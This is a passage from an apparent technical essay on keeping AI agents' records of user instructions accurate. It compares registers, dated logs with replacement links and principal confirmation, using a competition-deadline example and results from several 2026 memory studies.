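Suppose that on Tuesday the organiser again lets the agent post deadline reminders without approval, then withdraws that permission on Wednesday. The register could store the permission but omit the withdrawal, because the model treats it either as a duplicate of Monday's ban on publishing without approval or as a one-off correction, which the prompt tells it to ignore. The agent would then keep receiving the withdrawn permission.

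A method that reliably preserves instructions can also preserve stale ones. An ordinary summary might eventually drop the old permission, but the register would repeat it after every compaction. The register may also miss tentative instructions such as "Maybe hold off on publishing for now", because the model is prompted to discard anything that isn't clearly meant to last.

The obvious fix is to let a later message mark an entry as withdrawn. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) proposes a register in which each entry shows the message that established it and users can retire entries themselves. In Zhu's programming tests, a list of the requirements still in force stopped a small model from following withdrawn ones. Deciding case by case when to add further reminders did not detectably improve results.

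### A dated log with replacement links

A log goes further than a register because it keeps every remark, including the ones that no longer apply. Each entry quotes the principal and names any earlier entry that it replaces or withdraws. The competition thread would look like this, with the organiser as the source throughout:

| Entry | Day | Remark | Standing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before Monday | Teams have up to four members | Decided | New rule |
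| 2 | Before Monday | Entries close at midnight on Friday | Decided | New rule |
| 3 | Monday | "I'm leaning towards allowing a fifth member for design, let me think." | Tentative | None yet; might change 1 |
| 4 | Tuesday | "Entries must be in by 18:00." | Decided | Replaces 2 |
| 5 | Wednesday | "Scrap the 18:00 thing, midnight stands." | Decided | Withdraws 4 and restores 2 |
| 6 | Thursday | "Probably no late entries, unless the site goes down." | Tentative | None yet |

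Software can rebuild the current rules by processing the entries in order. A decided entry from the principal adds a rule or changes the entry it refers to. A tentative entry from the principal goes on a list of open questions, and an entry from anyone else changes nothing.

After entries 1 and 2, the limit is four members and the deadline is midnight. Entry 3 adds an open question about a fifth member. Entry 4 moves the deadline to 18:00, and entry 5 moves it back to midnight. Entry 6 adds an open question about late entries. A digest written from the result could read:

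"Teams may have up to four members. Entries close at midnight on Friday, not at 18:00 as announced on Tuesday. The organiser is considering a fifth member for design but hasn't decided. The organiser will probably refuse late entries unless the site goes down, but this isn't settled either."

The words "restores 2" matter. Without "midnight stands" in the organiser's message, the software would have to ask which deadline now applied.

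*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent built on this principle. Its rules and all changes to them are events in a log that software can only add to, and replaying the log produces the current state. *Springdrift* (2026) also keeps its records unchanged and replays them in order. No one seems to have published a test of using such a log to produce digests of rules that people follow, but two studies have tested the main parts with AI readers.

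### Who should apply the changes

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested whether models could tell from an access log if a service was currently allowed to write to a database. The logs contained grants, withdrawals, reinstatements and expiry dates, and a lower-ranking source couldn't overrule a higher one. Many logs came in pairs that differed only in the order of two events, which made the correct answer "approve" for one and "deny" for the other.

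Qwen2.5 14B scored 83% with eight events, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the scores with 256 events (the first row comes from a separate set of logs).

| Method | Qwen2.5 14B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log and answer | 48% | 51% |
| Read the whole log and reason at length | 64% | 73% |
| Apply each change to a table | 59% | 58% |
| Answer from a state that a fixed rule keeps current | 80% | 84% |

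In the last method, a model read one line at a time and turned it into a structured entry, and ordinary code applied the change. Qwen made one error in 35,744 lines. It could read individual events but couldn't reliably keep track of their combined effect. When it had to rewrite its own record of the current state every 16 events, it performed at chance. It omitted items that seemed inactive, even though it had space for them, and never recovered them.

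Reinstatements were especially difficult. With 64 events, Qwen2.5 14B wrongly refused 11 of 19 services that had lost and then regained access. "Midnight stands" is also a reinstatement, which is another reason to record it explicitly.

The study also shows mathematically why a system shouldn't choose remarks by relevance alone. Suppose a principal changes a rule back and forth in *m* messages, and a memory system keeps *b* of them without considering their order. For pairs of histories that differ only in the order of the last two messages, the average error of any reader is at least

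1/2 − *b*/(*m* − 1)

With 21 messages and room for two, the answer is right 40% of the time, not much better than guessing. Keeping only the last valid message on each subject would make it right every time.

Stronger models need less help. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 95% when it read a log of 256 events, four points below its score with the state built by the code. At 1,024 events the gap was 12 points. A good model of late 2026 should have no trouble with a six-entry competition log. The main benefit there is that people can trace each line of the digest to a quotation.

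A log has to identify speakers correctly as well as keep events in order. If the software mistakes a competitor for the organiser, "fifth members are fine now" becomes a rule until the organiser next posts about team size. Guo and Guo simulated a reader that missed 10% of remarks, reversed 5% and misjudged the speaker's rank in 6%. Its final answer was wrong 24% of the time when two remarks from lower-ranking sources followed the deciding one, and 70% of the time when 32 did. A busy channel full of competitors' guesses is therefore riskier than a quiet one. Software should take each author's identity from the posting account instead of letting a model infer it.

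All these logs used clear wording and known rules, and nobody in them thought aloud. The results support using a log to track status, but they don't show whether a model would label Monday's remark as tentative.

### Marking what has been replaced

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with conversations, which are closer to a competition channel. Its system, StateMem, stores each fact with its speaker, its place in the conversation and links to related facts. When a later message replaces a fact, StateMem keeps the old entry for inspection but hides it from the model that answers questions.

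The researchers tested StateMem on invented conversations in which values and rules change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly when it read the whole conversation and 17.4% when it had only the extracted facts. Marking replaced entries raised this to 29.8%, the largest gain from any one part, and the full system reached 36.3%. The questions targeted the kinds of error that StateMem is designed to prevent, so the researchers treat the improvement as an upper bound.

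A method that used fewer resources was to have the model write a short history before answering, listing the original value, each revision with its turn number, and the current value. Writing the history raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points across six memory and search systems, in tests of 60 questions each. Some of that gain came from showing the model more of the conversation, and the gain was 15 to 32 points when compared with a similar prompt that didn't ask for a history. For a digest, the model could list every remark about the deadline, with dates, before writing the line about it.

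One rule in that prompt is that later statements replace earlier ones, which fails when the last person to post has no authority. Guo and Guo built their own version of StateMem and found that it scored about as well as guessing when a lower-ranking source contradicted a higher one, because it chose between them by date.

Links to sources don't prevent every error either. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the evidence attached to a note may be incomplete, and that combining well-supported facts can add a connection that no source supports. For example, a digest might state that the organiser dropped the 18:00 deadline to give larger teams more time. The log has separate entries about the deadline and team size, but none connects them. Limiting each entry to one remark makes such additions easier to spot.

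### Confirmation by the principal

Only the organiser knows for certain what "I'm leaning towards" meant, so a system could ask them before it publishes an update. *Repair as Representational Work* proposes something similar for people who build software with AI. Later versions sometimes undo corrections the user has accepted, so a constraint enters the register only when the user confirms that a result satisfies it.

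This is a design proposal, and no published study seems to have tested whether confirmation reduces hardening or stale rules in digests. People may approve a summary without noticing its errors, as the students' high ratings in da Silva and Gama's study suggest. A specific question would probably work better than "Is this summary correct?" For Monday's remark, the system could ask, "Have you decided to allow a fifth member for design, or are you still considering it?"

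Confirmation also takes time. If the organiser withdraws the 18:00 deadline on Wednesday but doesn't approve the new digest until Friday evening, the old digest shows teams the wrong deadline for two days. The rule changes as soon as the organiser posts, so only the summary should wait for approval. Until then, the system could show a notice beside the old deadline quoting the organiser: "Scrap the 18:00 thing, midnight stands."

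### The cost of careful updates

The digest from the log has 49 words, compared with 18 in the faulty one. Much of the extra length covers questions the organiser hasn't settled, and some readers will skip them. Putting the current rules first and linking to the log would help people who only want to know the deadline, and it may help AI readers too. Guo and Guo found that adding the full log to the current state made a model's answers more like those it gave from the log alone.

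Logs and confirmations also create work. The method Guo and Guo tested needs a model call for every new message, and each item in the current state takes about twenty tokens whenever a model reads it. People have to settle unclear cases, and an organiser who gets a question after every casual remark may stop answering. It would make sense to ask only when a remark seems to change what somebody must, may or can't do.

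Accurate hedges can still leave people unsure what to do. For example, a team of five with a designer may read that the organiser is considering allowing a fifth member, but registration is open today. The digest shouldn't guess the outcome, but it can state the current rule: "The limit is four unless the organiser announces a change." The team then knows it can't register all five yet, and may want to ask the organiser when the decision will come.
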